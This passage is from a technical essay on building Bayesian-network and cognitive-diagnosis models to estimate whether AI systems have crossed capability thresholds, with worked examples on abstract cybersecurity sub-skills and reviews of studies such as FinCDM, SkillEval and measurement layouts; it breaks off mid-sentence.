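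A chain also has no sub-skills. It can show that a system probably falls short of a level, but not which ability is missing.

### A threshold computed from sub-skills

The third structure keeps the sub-skills as separate hidden variables and makes them the parents of the threshold variable. If the rule for computing the threshold from the sub-skills is definite, the threshold variable's table contains only zeros and ones.

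Suppose that, after testing, the probability that an AI system has each of the four cybersecurity sub-skills is 0.4 for finding flaws, 0.9 for writing exploits, 0.9 for moving through a network and 0.8 for planning. This example treats the sub-skills as independent to keep the arithmetic short.

| Rule for crossing the threshold | Probability of a crossing | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| All four sub-skills | 0.26 | A system with everything it needs for one route can count as below the threshold |
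| Any three of the four | 0.77 | A system that can't write exploits can count as above it |
| Either complete route | 0.75 | The rule leaves out any route that the designers didn't think of |
| Graded: 0.95 with four, 0.5 with three, 0.1 with two | 0.52 | The result mixes doubt about the system with doubt about the definition |

The test results are the same in every row, but the probability ranges from 0.26 to 0.77 depending on the rule. Many individual task results could not change it that much.

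The "any three" and "either route" rules give almost the same probability here, but they classify different systems as dangerous. A system that can only find flaws and write exploits meets OpenAI's second condition but fails "any three", because it has only two of the four sub-skills. Counting sub-skills works best when they are roughly interchangeable.

A level definition can also combine counting with fixed requirements. West and colleagues describe a progression in which students normally learn one skill first and another last, with three in between that they can learn in any order. A student with only the first skill is at the lowest level. Each middle skill raises the level by one, and a student with all five skills is at the highest level. Students at the same level can have different skills, so the network predicts task results from the specific skills a student has and uses the level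 only for reporting.

A graded rule makes sense when a human attacker could make up for some of what the system lacks. The designers then don't know whether three sub-skills are enough, and the 0.5 in the table represents that uncertainty. More testing would not remove this uncertainty, so they should report it separately from the probabilities of the sub-skills.

For AI thresholds, the computed variable is generally the best of the three structures, because the published definitions combine abilities with "and" and "or". Designers can still keep two thresholds nested by making sure that every combination of sub-skills that satisfies the rule for Critical also satisfies the rule for High.

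### Links between sub-skills, and how finely to divide them

Sub-skills are rarely independent, and the error from assuming they are grows with their number. If a level requires five sub-skills, each with a probability of 0.8, the level has a probability of 0.33 if they are independent and 0.80 if they always occur together. Designers who split one sub-skill into five and omit the links between them could therefore make the level look much less probable without any new evidence.

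A link between two skills can be a tendency or a strict prerequisite. West and colleagues give a table in which a student at Level 1 in IP addressing has a probability of 0.14 of being at Level 3 or 4 in a related topic, the rules of the internet protocol. For a student at Level 5 in addressing, the probability is 0.55. In a second version of the table, the probability is zero for students at addressing Levels 1 and 2, so Level 3 in addressing is a prerequisite for Level 3 or 4 in the protocol rules. Researchers can test statistically whether the zeros fit the data, if they have enough of it.

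If evaluators assign zero probability to a combination of skills, no later evidence can raise it. Suppose they believe that a system must be able to write exploits before it can plan a long operation. If they assign a prior of 0.02 to a system being able to plan such an operation but not write exploits, five passes with a likelihood ratio of 4 each raise the probability to 0.95. If they assign zero, the probability stays at zero however many tasks the system passes. The order in which students learn skills is weak evidence about language models, which learn from text of every level of difficulty. A small probability is therefore safer than zero unless the prerequisite is logically necessary.

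A design team can't easily see all the links in a network with more than a few sub-skills. Almond (2007), in *i Can Name That Bayesian Network in Two Matrixes!*, proposed writing the network as two tables that experts can edit in a spreadsheet. One is the Q-matrix, and the other is an inverse covariance matrix with a row and a column for every sub-skill. A zero in a cell of the second matrix means that the two sub-skills have no direct link once the others are known.

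How finely to divide the sub-skills depends on the purpose. The Cisco team chose an intermediate level of detail. In the exam data, some groups of students had grasped the central idea of a chapter and others hadn't, so a level built around one idea could account for results on several related questions. Different classes also taught the topics in different orders, so students who had taken two courses could have the same level on a single broad scale but very different abilities, which separate scales for each topic could describe.

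For a capability threshold, a sub-skill is worth dividing only if some systems could have one part without the other and the difference would affect the decision. Some tasks also have to separate the parts, or the data could support only one variable.

### Whether ability comes in classes

A common objection to this approach is that ability is continuous. Nobody gains a skill in an instant, so classes such as "has" and "lacks", or "low", "medium" and "high", are divisions the designers impose.

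The usual tables for these networks already allow for this, because they treat the classes as slices of a continuous scale. CPTtools, a software package for building such tables, assumes that ability is normally distributed among test-takers. For a skill with three states, it divides the test-takers into thirds by ability and represents each third by its median. On a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, these medians are −0.97, 0 and 0.97. With five states they are −1.28, −0.52, 0, 0.52 and 1.28. Adding more states approximates the continuous scale more closely.

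Dividing a continuous ability into a few states loses some information. If a test-taker of average ability has a 0.50 chance of passing a task, then on a typical curve someone at the bottom of the middle third has a chance of about 0.33, and someone at the top of that third has about 0.67. A three-state network gives both of them 0.50.

Some evidence also suggests that classes are not always artificial. In the Cisco exam data, students clustered into those who had understood an idea and those who hadn't. This evidence is limited because the method that found these clusters can also divide continuous data into groups.

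The slices are also harder to define for AI systems than for students, because "average ability" is relative to a population. There is no obvious population of frontier models, and what was average last year may be low today. Designers could instead tie each state to a written description, such as "exploits flaws of this type without hints", but they would then have to estimate the pass rates for each description rather than read them off a curve.

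A safety framework needs a threshold because its safeguards either apply or don't. Continuous measurement would still require a threshold, but would make it easier to see when a system is close to it. Designers who care most about borderline systems should therefore use more states near the threshold.

### Writing the Q-matrix

The next step is to decide which tasks require which sub-skills. Here is a constructed Q-matrix for the cybersecurity example, in which 1 means that the task requires the sub-skill.

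| Task | Finding flaws | Writing exploits | Moving through a network | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate a planted flaw in source code | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write an exploit for a documented flaw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Find and exploit an undocumented flaw | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reach a second machine from the first | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Complete an operation on a simulated network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

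Only the last task tests planning, and it also tests two other sub-skills. A further task could test planning alone by supplying working exploits and access to every machine, so that the only difficulty is choosing the order of the steps.

A missing 1, meaning a required sub-skill that isn't marked for a task, can cause a larger error than a badly estimated pass rate. Suppose that writing an exploit for a documented flaw also requires planning, but this requirement isn't marked. A model that can write exploits but can't plan fails three such tasks. With a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2, these failures wrongly lower the estimated probability that it can write exploits from 0.50 to about 0.02.

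*From Scores to Skills* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how experts wrote a Q-matrix for FinCDM, a framework that tests language models' financial knowledge. Kuang, Zhu and colleagues took 70 concepts, such as fixed assets and long-term investment decisions, from the outline of the Chinese exam for certified public accountants. An undergraduate, a master's student and an associate professor of finance each wrote one question per concept, for a total of 210.

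The experts checked the questions in two rounds:

1. The two who hadn't written a question judged whether it was clear and relevant, and whether it matched its concept.
2. The same two independently labelled it with one or more of the 70 concepts. If their labels differed from each other or from the author's, all three discussed the question and settled the final labels.

Agreement on which concept each question tested was very high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.937 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But the experts had written each question to test one particular concept, and agreement would probably be lower for long AI tasks that someone else had designed for another purpose. People who agree on a label can also overlook the same hidden requirement.

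FinCDM's results include a likely case of this. All the questions are in Chinese, but ability in Chinese is not among the 70 concepts. Falcon-7B mastered none of the 70, and Kuang and colleagues attribute its poor performance to a lack of Chinese training data. It may also know little accounting, but the test can't show whether it does because every question also requires Chinese.

The Q-matrix worked better for finding gaps in an existing test. The experts used the same concepts to label 101 accounting questions from FinEval, a widely used Chinese benchmark. The questions covered only 38 of the 70 concepts, and many of them concerned the same few. Commercial law came up 13 times, so a model's average score depends heavily on whether it knows that subject.

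Kuang and colleagues ran 30 models and counted a concept as mastered if its estimated probability of mastery was above 0.9.

| Model | Share of answers correct | Concepts mastered, of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4 | 0.63 | 40 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.77 | 39 |
| Doubao 256k | 0.84 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 20 |

GLM4 mastered the most concepts despite a fairly low score. This may be because its correct answers were concentrated in certain concepts, while Doubao often got two out of three questions right on a concept and so fell short of mastery. But with only three questions per concept, one lucky answer can make a large difference.

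FinCDM uses matrix co-factorisation rather than a Bayesian network. It gives each question, model and concept a short list of numbers and adjusts them until their products reproduce both the models' answers and the Q-matrix. The method reproduced the answers with an accuracy of 0.94, against 0.75 for the better of two alternatives. But Kuang and colleagues had fitted it to those same answers, so its accuracy is only weak evidence that the 70 concepts are the right ones.

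They also checked one diagnosis by hand. FinCDM indicated that Claude 3.5 lacked two concepts, and the model had answered all six questions on them wrongly. Five auditing experts who hadn't seen the labels then said what each question tested, and four of them chose the original concept for every question, which supports the labels. But the case was an easy test of the diagnosis, because counting wrong answers would have given the same result.

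### From the Q-matrix to a probability table

A Q-matrix shows which sub-skills a task requires but not how they combine. Psychometricians call the conjunctive rule from the fraction-subtraction study DINA, for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". The related DINO model replaces "and" with "or", so any one of the skills is enough. G-DINA allows a separate probability of success for every combination of skills. Kuang and colleagues point out that all three models depend heavily on a correct Q-matrix.

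*Bayesian Networks in Educational Assessment* (Yan, Zapata and Almond, 2021), a tutorial for test designers, includes a variant of DINA in which each further missing skill lowers the chance of success. Each skill has a bypass probability, which is the chance that someone without the skill can work around its absence, and the task has an overall slip probability. With made-up values of 0.1 for the slip probability and 0.3 for each bypass probability, the chance of success is 0.90 with all the skills, 0.27 with one missing and 0.08 with two missing.

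These rules treat each skill as present or absent. When skills have several states, the tables grow quickly. West and colleagues give a table for a networking task that depends on one skill with three levels and another with five, so the table has 15 rows. The probability of success is 0.8 in the four rows where both skills are high enough and 0.1 in the other eleven. A task that depends on five skills with three states each needs $3^5=243$ rows.

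Nobody can sensibly choose 243 probabilities one by one, and there is rarely enough data to estimate them all. Even if the 325 students in the fraction study had been spread evenly over 243 rows, each row would have had fewer than two. Almond (2019) notes in *DiBello Models* that when skills tend to occur together, few test-takers are high on one and low on another. The rows for these uneven combinations therefore have the least data, though they may matter most for AI systems.

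### The DiBello models

Experts often can't state a probability for every row of a table, but they can say whether a task needs all its skills or whether strength in one makes up for weakness in another. The psychometrician Lou DiBello suggested building the tables from these judgements while he and his colleagues were developing a biology test called Biomass. *Models for Conditional Probability Tables in Educational Assessment* (Almond, DiBello and colleagues, 2001) turned the judgements into complete tables. *Modeling Conditional Probabilities in Complex Educational Assessments* (Mislevy, Almond and colleagues, 2002) then used them as priors and updated them with data. The first version of the method proved too inflexible, and *An IRT-Based Parameterization for Conditional Probability Tables* (Almond, 2015) replaced it with a three-step procedure.

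Each state of each parent skill maps to a number. For three states, the numbers are −0.97, 0 and 0.97, the values at the middle of each third of the population.

**Combine.** A rule turns the numbers in each row into a single value $Z$, the effective ability for that task. For $K$ skills with values $\theta_k$, slopes $\alpha_k$ and difficulty $\beta$, the three main rules are

$$Z_{\text{comp}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\theta_k-\beta,\qquad Z_{\text{conj}}=\min_k \alpha_k\theta_k-\beta,\qquad Z_{\text{disj}}=\max_k \alpha_k\theta_k-\beta$$

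In the compensatory rule, a skill with a larger slope has more weight. Dividing by $\sqrt{K}$ keeps the spread of $Z$ from growing with the number of parents. The conjunctive rule uses the weakest skill. The disjunctive rule uses the strongest, which suits a task with several alternative solutions.

**Convert.** A logistic curve turns $Z$ into a probability of success:

$$P(\text{pass})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.7Z}}$$

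The factor 1.7 makes this curve almost identical to one based on the normal distribution. When $Z$ is 0, the probability is 0.5.

The table below is a constructed example for a task that depends on two skills, each with three states. Both slopes are 1 and the difficulty is 0. The table shows only six of the nine combinations of states because swapping the two skills' states gives the same result.

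| Skills | Conjunctive | Compensatory | Disjunctive |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| High, medium | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| High, low | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Medium, medium | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Medium, low | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Low, low | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

For one high and one low skill, the conjunctive value is −0.97, which gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{1.7\times 0.97}) = 0.16$. The compensatory value is 0 because the two skills cancel out. With five parents, the compensatory rule needs only five slopes and one difficulty to fill all 243 rows.

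### What the rule implies for uneven abilities

The three rules give fairly similar probabilities of passing for systems whose two skills are equal. They differ most for a system that is high on one skill and low on the other, where the probability is 0.16, 0.50 or 0.84 depending on the rule.

The choice of rule affects whether a pass favours the uneven system or one that is medium on both skills. Under the conjunctive rule, a pass is about three times as probable for the medium system, so five independent passes favour it by about 280 to 1. Under the disjunctive rule, five independent passes favour the uneven system by about 13 to 1. Under the compensatory rule, passes and fails don't help distinguish the two systems, however many tasks of this kind the evaluators run.

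A wrong rule can produce a false alarm. Suppose the designers believe a set of tasks needs both skills, but a model that is strong in only one skill has found a way to solve them with either. It then passes 84% of them. The conjunctive table predicts the same pass rate for a model that is strong in both, so the posterior would favour high ability on both. If the capability level requires both skills, the evaluators would place the model above a threshold it hasn't crossed. Tasks that test the weak skill alone would reveal the mistake.

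Even when a task needs every skill, it may need much more of one than of another. A mathematical word problem might require a lot of calculation but only basic reading. CPTtools handles this with an offset conjunctive rule, in which each skill has its own difficulty:

$$Z=\alpha\,\min_k(\theta_k-\beta_k)$$

In a hypothetical cybersecurity task, the difficulty is 0.5 for writing exploits and −1.5 for planning, with a slope of 1. A system that is strong at writing exploits and weak at planning has a 0.69 probability of passing. If its abilities are reversed, the probability is 0.08. The plain conjunctive rule gives a probability of 0.16 in both cases.

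Under an inhibitor rule, one skill matters only up to a minimum, and a test-taker below that minimum can do no better than guess. For example, someone who barely reads English can only guess at a word problem written in it. For AI agents, using the testing software correctly could be such a skill, because a model that can't issue commands in the required format will fail a cybersecurity task regardless of what it knows about cybersecurity.

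### Partial credit

Many AI tasks have intermediate stages, and scoring them as pass or fail discards useful evidence. The first DiBello models used the graded response model, which calculates the probability of reaching at least each score, then subtracts neighbouring probabilities to get the probability of each exact score. To keep these differences from becoming negative, every score must have the same slope, and every step must depend on the same skills in the same way.

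Almond recommends the partial credit model when the steps need different skills. Each step up in score has its own value $Z_r$, with its own rule, and the probability of a final score of $s$ is

$$P(X=s)\propto \exp\Big(1.7\sum_{r=1}^{s}Z_r\Big)$$

where the sum is 0 for the lowest score.

He illustrates it with a problem in which one student scored 75% on a test and another got 8 of 12 questions right, and the pupil must say who did better. Recognising which numbers matter requires only mathematical language, but comparing them also requires skill with fractions. The original scoring scheme had another score for converting the numbers without comparing them, but few pupils received it, so it was merged with full credit.

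An exploit task has a similar structure. In a made-up example, a model scores 1 for finding the flaw and 2 for also exploiting it. The first step depends only on the sub-skill of finding flaws, and the second depends on both finding and exploiting them, combined by the conjunctive rule.

| Finding flaws | Writing exploits | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
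| Medium | Medium | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Low | High | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

With pass-or-fail scoring and the conjunctive rule, the first and last systems would each have a 0.16 probability of passing, so the result could not be used to distinguish them. With partial credit, the system that can find flaws is more than four times as likely to score 1 as the one that can't, which is almost six times as likely to score 0.

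## Setting the probabilities for AI systems

The cybersecurity examples so far have used made-up pass rates. A real network needs a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate for every task, or slopes and difficulties from which to calculate them. Mislevy and colleagues estimated theirs from the answers of 325 students, but evaluators cannot get 325 frontier models to test. They can instead estimate these numbers from the results of thousands of weaker models, calculate them from ratings of how demanding each task is, or ask experts.

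### Calibration on thousands of models

Some public leaderboards include question-by-question results for thousands of language models. *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses such results for 3,811 models on 9,523 questions from five benchmarks. The benchmarks cover competition mathematics, graduate-level science, logic puzzles, multi-step reasoning and following precise instructions.

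To build the Q-matrix, GPT-4o-mini listed the skills that each question required, and a clustering program grouped the 13,276 different descriptions by similarity into 100 skills. Three annotators with engineering degrees then checked a sample of 780 skill assignments, and the majority accepted 652 (83.6%). They judged whether a question required the skill assigned to it, but not whether it also required skills that GPT-4o-mini had left out, so their check couldn't find 1s missing from the matrix.

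The probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

$$P(X_{ij}=\text{correct})=\sigma\big(f(a_j(\theta_i-d_j)\odot q_j)\big)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's list of 100 mastery scores, each between 0 and 1, and $d_j$ is the question's difficulty on each skill. $a_j$ sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Multiplying by $q_j$, the question's row of the Q-matrix, removes the skills the question doesn't require. The function $f$ is a small neural network with no negative weights, so a higher mastery score never lowers the predicted chance of success. $\sigma$ is the logistic function. SkillEval estimates $a_j$ and $d_j$ from the question's wording, so it can also make predictions for new questions.

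A mastery score has meaning only in relation to the difficulty of the questions, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that the model has a 70% probability of having the skill or a 70% pass rate. To say which models had mastered a skill, Arda and colleagues had to add a rule that the predicted pass rate, averaged over all the questions for that skill, must exceed 0.5. SkillEval also gives each model a single best estimate and no posterior distribution, so it can't give the probability that a model has crossed a threshold without further work.

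However, it can supply something close to a conditional probability table. The next table gives the pass rates for two questions that each involve two skills, with the models grouped by which skills they had mastered. One question is a puzzle that requires tracking a series of events and who holds which book. The other involves a word limit and a dialogue in Urdu.

| Skills mastered | Book-trading puzzle | Word limit and Urdu |
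|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| First only | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| Second only | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The puzzle roughly follows the conjunctive rule, but its false-positive rate ranges from 0.10 to 0.33 depending on which skills the model lacks. A model with both skills is 7.4 times as likely to pass as a model with neither, but only 2.2 times as likely as a model with just the first skill. On the other question, the first skill alone is enough. Both questions have two 1s in the Q-matrix, so only the results could show this difference. These two examples are hand-picked, and most frontier evaluations have far too few test-takers to fill in such a table.

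Arda and colleagues trained SkillEval five times from different random starting points. Scores for the same skill correlated at 0.96 on average between runs. For IRTNet, a rival method whose dimensions have no names, the correlation was about zero, and it rose to between 0.10 and 0.43 after the researchers rotated the runs into the best possible alignment. SkillEval is more stable because the Q-matrix fixes which questions each score refers to. But all five runs used the same Q-matrix, so they would all repeat any errors in it.

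Its predictions were less impressive. AUC, the measure below, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| One overall ability per model | 0.86 | not possible |
| IRTNet, largest version | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| SkillEval | 0.82 | 0.72 |

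The simplest method did best on familiar questions. It gives each model a single ability but estimates a separate difficulty and slope for every question, while SkillEval infers these from the question's wording. SkillEval was better at predicting each model's score on a whole benchmark. In mathematics, for example, its predictions correlated at 0.977 with the real scores, against 0.852 for a smaller version of IRTNet.

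A further test casts doubt on whether the 100 scores measure separate skills. Arda and colleagues compared each skill score with the models' accuracy on new questions for that skill. The correlation was 0.35 controlling for overall accuracy, 0.14 controlling for accuracy on each benchmark, and 0.02 controlling for accuracy on each of 38 subtasks. The skill scores therefore added almost no information beyond subtask accuracy.

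Once SkillEval has its question parameters, it can profile a new model from a few answers. The researchers tested this on 200 models held out of the training data, comparing random questions with adaptive ones. In the adaptive version, a program repeatedly picks a question whose result is hard to predict, preferring questions that require several skills. After 20 adaptive answers, the average error in predicted benchmark scores was 0.061, the same as after 100 random answers. With no answers, the error was only 0.095, because assuming that a new model is typical already gives a fair guess.

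The skill profile estimated from 20 answers to adaptively chosen questions had a correlation of 0.42 with the profile from all 7,618 available answers, slightly lower than the 0.45 for 100 answers to random questions. This comparison is more relevant because a capability level depends on the skills. Neither correlation is high enough to classify a model on a single skill with confidence.

### A yes-or-no version that uses the text of the questions

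Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, stay closer to Mislevy's network. They treat each skill as present or absent, use the conjunctive DINA rule, and estimate a true-positive and a false-positive rate for each question. They used the answers of 2,765 models to 903 hard competition mathematics problems, which they sorted into 28 skills.

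Twenty-eight yes-or-no skills have about 268 million combinations, too many to go through for every model, so the algorithm redraws one skill of one model at a time. Like the procedure in the 1999 study, it alternates between drawing the test-takers' skills and updating the pass rates. Unlike that procedure, it also draws in every round whether each question requires each skill, and it calculates each pass rate from counts averaged with those of earlier rounds instead of drawing the rate at random.

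The wording of the questions affects how the algorithm revises the Q-matrix. A program first groups problems with similar text and solutions, and each group becomes a skill in a provisional Q-matrix. The researchers then choose how much to trust this matrix. If they set their confidence at 0.9, each entry starts with odds of 9 to 1 in its favour, and the algorithm is more likely than not to change it only if the answers favour the change by more than 9 to 1.

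The algorithm was tested on simulated models whose skills were known. One of the harder cases had 30 skills, 1,000 questions, 3,000 models, a true-positive rate of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 0.3. The algorithm recovered nearly all of the Q-matrix and classified 98% of the individual skills correctly. But it classified all 30 skills correctly for only 61% of the models, because small errors add up across skills. This matters for any capability level that requires many sub-skills at once.

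Adding models hardly helped. With 1,000 models instead of 3,000, the share of fully correct profiles was 60%. Doubling the number of questions raised it to 94%. Switching to better questions, with rates of 0.8 and 0.2, raised it further, to 98% even with 1,000 questions. More models improve the estimates of the pass rates, but only more or better tasks can improve the assessment of a particular model.

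The simulated answers followed the conjunctive rule that the algorithm assumes, so these results don't show that real models follow it. There is also a proof that estimates of this kind converge on the truth, but it assumes that every combination of skills occurs among the test-takers, which is impossible with 28 skills and 2,765 models.

Evaluators could put the estimated rates into a Bayesian network and use Bayes' rule to calculate posteriors for a new model, but a skill marked "present" might not reach the level that a safety framework describes. The algorithm divides models into a stronger and a weaker group wherever the division best fits their answers. If every model in the sample were far below the framework's threshold, the algorithm would still label some of them as having the skill.

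### Rating the tasks

Evaluators can avoid relying on a population of systems if they know how much each task demands. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) introduced measurement layouts, which are Bayesian networks in which the demands of each task are known and the abilities of one system are hidden. A layout can also include biases, such as a preference for turning left, and a variable for unexplained noise. Burden and colleagues objected that standard test theory defines ability and difficulty relative to a population, so both can change whenever a new system joins, as happens constantly in AI.

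They tried the method on 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents search for a reward in a simulated arena. The 69 tasks differed in how large the reward was, how far away it was and where it lay. The network calculates an agent's chance of success in four steps:

1. Subtract the distance of the reward, and a penalty if it is behind the agent, from the agent's navigation ability. Adjust for any preference for left or right.
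2. Subtract the smallness of the reward from the agent's visual ability.
3. Turn each result into a number between 0 and 1 with a logistic curve.
4. Multiply the two numbers and allow for noise.

Multiplying means that an agent needs both vision and navigation to succeed, since good navigation doesn't help an agent that can't see the reward. Bayes' rule then makes it possible to infer the agent's abilities from its successes and failures. An agent that fails only when the reward is far away probably has poor navigation, while one that fails only when the reward is small probably has poor vision.

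Abilities are measured in the same units as task demands, so a navigation score refers to a distance. The scale ends at 5.3 because no task required more. The best agent succeeded 99% of the time and reached the maximum on both abilities, so the tasks could not measure how far its abilities exceeded the maximum.

Language tasks rarely have a natural unit such as distance. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) used written rubrics to rate each task's demand for an ability from 0 (none) to 5 (very high). GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated about 19,500 benchmark questions on 18 abilities. The researchers dropped two abilities because the ratings disagreed too much. They merged the other 16 into eight because questions that demanded a lot of one ability often demanded a lot of certain others.

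For the 16 retained abilities, the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. The ratings were within one level of each other on at least 74% of questions. That may be close enough to compare systems, but an error of one level could put a system on the wrong side of a threshold.

### From demands to pass rates

The method of Prunty and colleagues compares a system's ability $c_k$ with the demand $D_{jk}$ of task $j$. The difference is the margin:

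$$m_{jk}=c_k-D_{jk}$$

One unit is one demand level. If a task needs only one ability and there are no other adjustments, a system has a 0.50 chance of passing when its ability equals the demand, 0.73 when its ability is one level above the demand, and 0.27 when it is one level below.

When a task needs several abilities, a soft minimum combines their margins. If the task needs $K$ abilities, the combined value is

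$$z_j=b-\frac{1}{\tau}\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} e^{-\tau m_{jk}}\Big)$$

and the logistic curve turns $z_j$ into a probability. The intercept $b$ raises or lowers the chance of success on every task. The number $\tau$ controls how far the weakest ability dominates. Near zero, the formula gives the average margin, which is a compensatory rule. As $\tau$ grows, the result approaches the smallest margin, which is a conjunctive rule.

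In the constructed example below, the intercept is zero and two systems have the same average margin. One is two levels above the first demand and one level below the second. The other is half a level above both.

| Rule | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin ($\tau$ near 0) | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Soft minimum ($\tau=1$) | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Weakest ability ($\tau$ very large) | 0.27 | 0.62 |

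Prunty and colleagues chose $\tau$ by simulation. They created 20 artificial agents with known abilities, simulated their answers and tried to recover the abilities. For each of the eight abilities, they calculated the correlation between the true and estimated values. The lowest of the eight correlations was 0.61 with $\tau=0$, 0.76 with $\tau=1$ and 0.72 with $\tau=2$, so they chose $\tau=1$.

The researchers used the same rule to simulate the answers and to analyse them. The test therefore shows which rule makes abilities easiest to recover when that rule is true, but not whether real AI systems fail in that way. The researchers leave that question to future work, so for now a threshold probability from this method depends on an untested assumption about how far strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another.

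### Why a threshold needs an anchor

A more serious problem for capability thresholds appeared with the same 20 agents. The researchers compared estimating a separate intercept for each agent with estimating one intercept shared by all agents. They then checked how well each method recovered an agent's overall level, meaning its average, and its profile shape, meaning its strengths and weaknesses relative to that average.

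| Correlation between true and estimated values | Separate intercepts | Shared intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Profile shape | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Overall level | 0.12 | 0.98 |

With separate intercepts, the analysis showed what each agent was relatively good at but almost nothing about how good it was overall. This is because raising all of an agent's abilities by one level and lowering its intercept by one leaves every predicted pass rate unchanged.

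Suppose one system has abilities of 4 and 3 and an intercept of −1, and another has abilities of 3 and 2 and an intercept of 0. The two systems have the same chance of passing any given task. If the threshold on the first ability is 3.5, only the first system has crossed it, but evaluators could not tell from test results which one had. However many tasks they ran, the posterior probability that a system had crossed the threshold would depend on the prior.

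A shared intercept removes this freedom, because a system that passes more tasks must then have greater abilities. But the correlation of 0.98 supports threshold claims less than it appears to. The artificial agents were designed to share an intercept, so the assumption was true for them. The correlation would also be the same if every estimate were one level too high. It shows that the method puts the agents in the right order with roughly the right spacing, which is enough to compare them but not to place any of them above or below a fixed threshold.

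Prunty and colleagues warn that the levels are relative to the other systems in the analysis and that adding or removing a system may shift them all. If a developer used such a scale for a safety threshold, adding a competitor's model to the comparison could move the developer's own model across the threshold.

A threshold therefore needs an anchor, which is something outside the comparison that fixes where the scale lies. None of these studies anchored a scale to a safety framework, but evaluators could try several approaches:

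- They could rate tasks in measurable units, as in the Animal-AI study. A cybersecurity example might be the number of machines that an attacker has to pass through.
- They could set the intercept to zero by definition, so that a system is at level 4 in an ability if it passes half of the tasks that demand level 4 of that ability and nothing else. The scale would then be only as good as the ratings.
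- They could give the same tasks to people whose abilities they already know. If a threshold refers to scarce human experts, the scores of such experts would show where it lies.

Prunty and colleagues suggest testing people on parts of their question set, although for a different purpose. Each person can answer only a small share of the 19,500 questions, so the human reference points would be less precise than the estimates for AI systems.

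Including the same older models in every analysis would take less work and keep the scale steady from year to year, but it wouldn't show which point on the scale matches a threshold's written definition.

### Reading off the probability of a crossing

Once the scale has an anchor, it is easy to calculate the probability that a system's ability exceeds a given level. The algorithm that Prunty and colleagues used produces 8,000 draws from the posterior for each system. Each draw is one complete set of abilities that is plausible given the results. The probability is the share of draws in which the ability exceeds the level.

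The method was applied to six real systems, and the table below uses the results for action planning and simulation. The last two columns use a normal distribution to approximate the share of draws. The lines at 2 and 4 are illustrative and don't come from any safety framework.

| System | Mean (SD) | Probability above 2 | Probability above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.25 (0.34) | over 0.99 | 0.77 |
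| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.37 (0.15) | 0.99 | under 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.31 (0.25) | 0.89 | under 0.01 |
| o4-mini | 1.63 (0.15) | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.34 (0.14) | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.03 (0.12) | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

If the anchor were wrong by half a level, the 0.77 for Gemini 3.1 Pro could be 0.99 or 0.23. The standard deviations don't include this uncertainty, or any uncertainty about the demand ratings, the soft minimum, or the assumption that one demand level makes the same difference for every ability.

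For a level that requires two abilities, evaluators would count the draws in which both are high enough. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest correlation between two abilities across the draws had an absolute value of 0.88, so multiplying the abilities' separate probabilities could again give a wrong answer.

The question set also contained very few questions at high demand levels, and none reached level 5 on any of the eight abilities. Level 4 accounted for 7% of the questions that needed semantic memory or object permanence, 2% for episodic memory and social cognition, 1% for information integration and control, and a share that rounded to zero for action planning and simulation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.77 probability of exceeding level 4 therefore comes almost entirely from tasks at levels 1 to 3.

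The logistic curve makes such an extrapolation possible. In a constructed example with one ability and an intercept of zero, a system with ability 4 passes 88% of level 2 tasks and a system with ability 6 passes 98%. On level 5 tasks, the rates would be 27% and 73%. Evaluators who have only the level 2 tasks must infer this 46-point difference from a 10-point one. A scoring fault that rejected a tenth of the stronger system's correct answers would lower its level 2 pass rate to about 88%, the same as the weaker system's.

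Five of the six systems had estimates between 5.7 and 6.4 for semantic memory, above the top of the rating scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the fewest questions correctly, 45%, but had the highest estimate for object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. Its estimate was 1.58, and the next highest was 0.27. This could be a real strength, or it could be an error, because estimates for object permanence tended to be closely linked to those for another ability.

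### Asking experts

Evaluators may have no earlier model that reached the highest capability levels and no tasks hard enough to test for them. Experts then have to estimate the probabilities, which evaluators enter as priors that later results can change.

Prunty and colleagues argue that people are poor at predicting what an opaque AI system can do but good at describing what their own work requires. For a cybersecurity task, an interviewer would therefore do better to ask about people than about models. The interviewer could ask, "Of 100 professionals who can write exploits, how many would complete this task?" and then ask how many people who can't write exploits might still pass by guessing, finding a published solution or taking another route.

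A structured procedure could run as follows:

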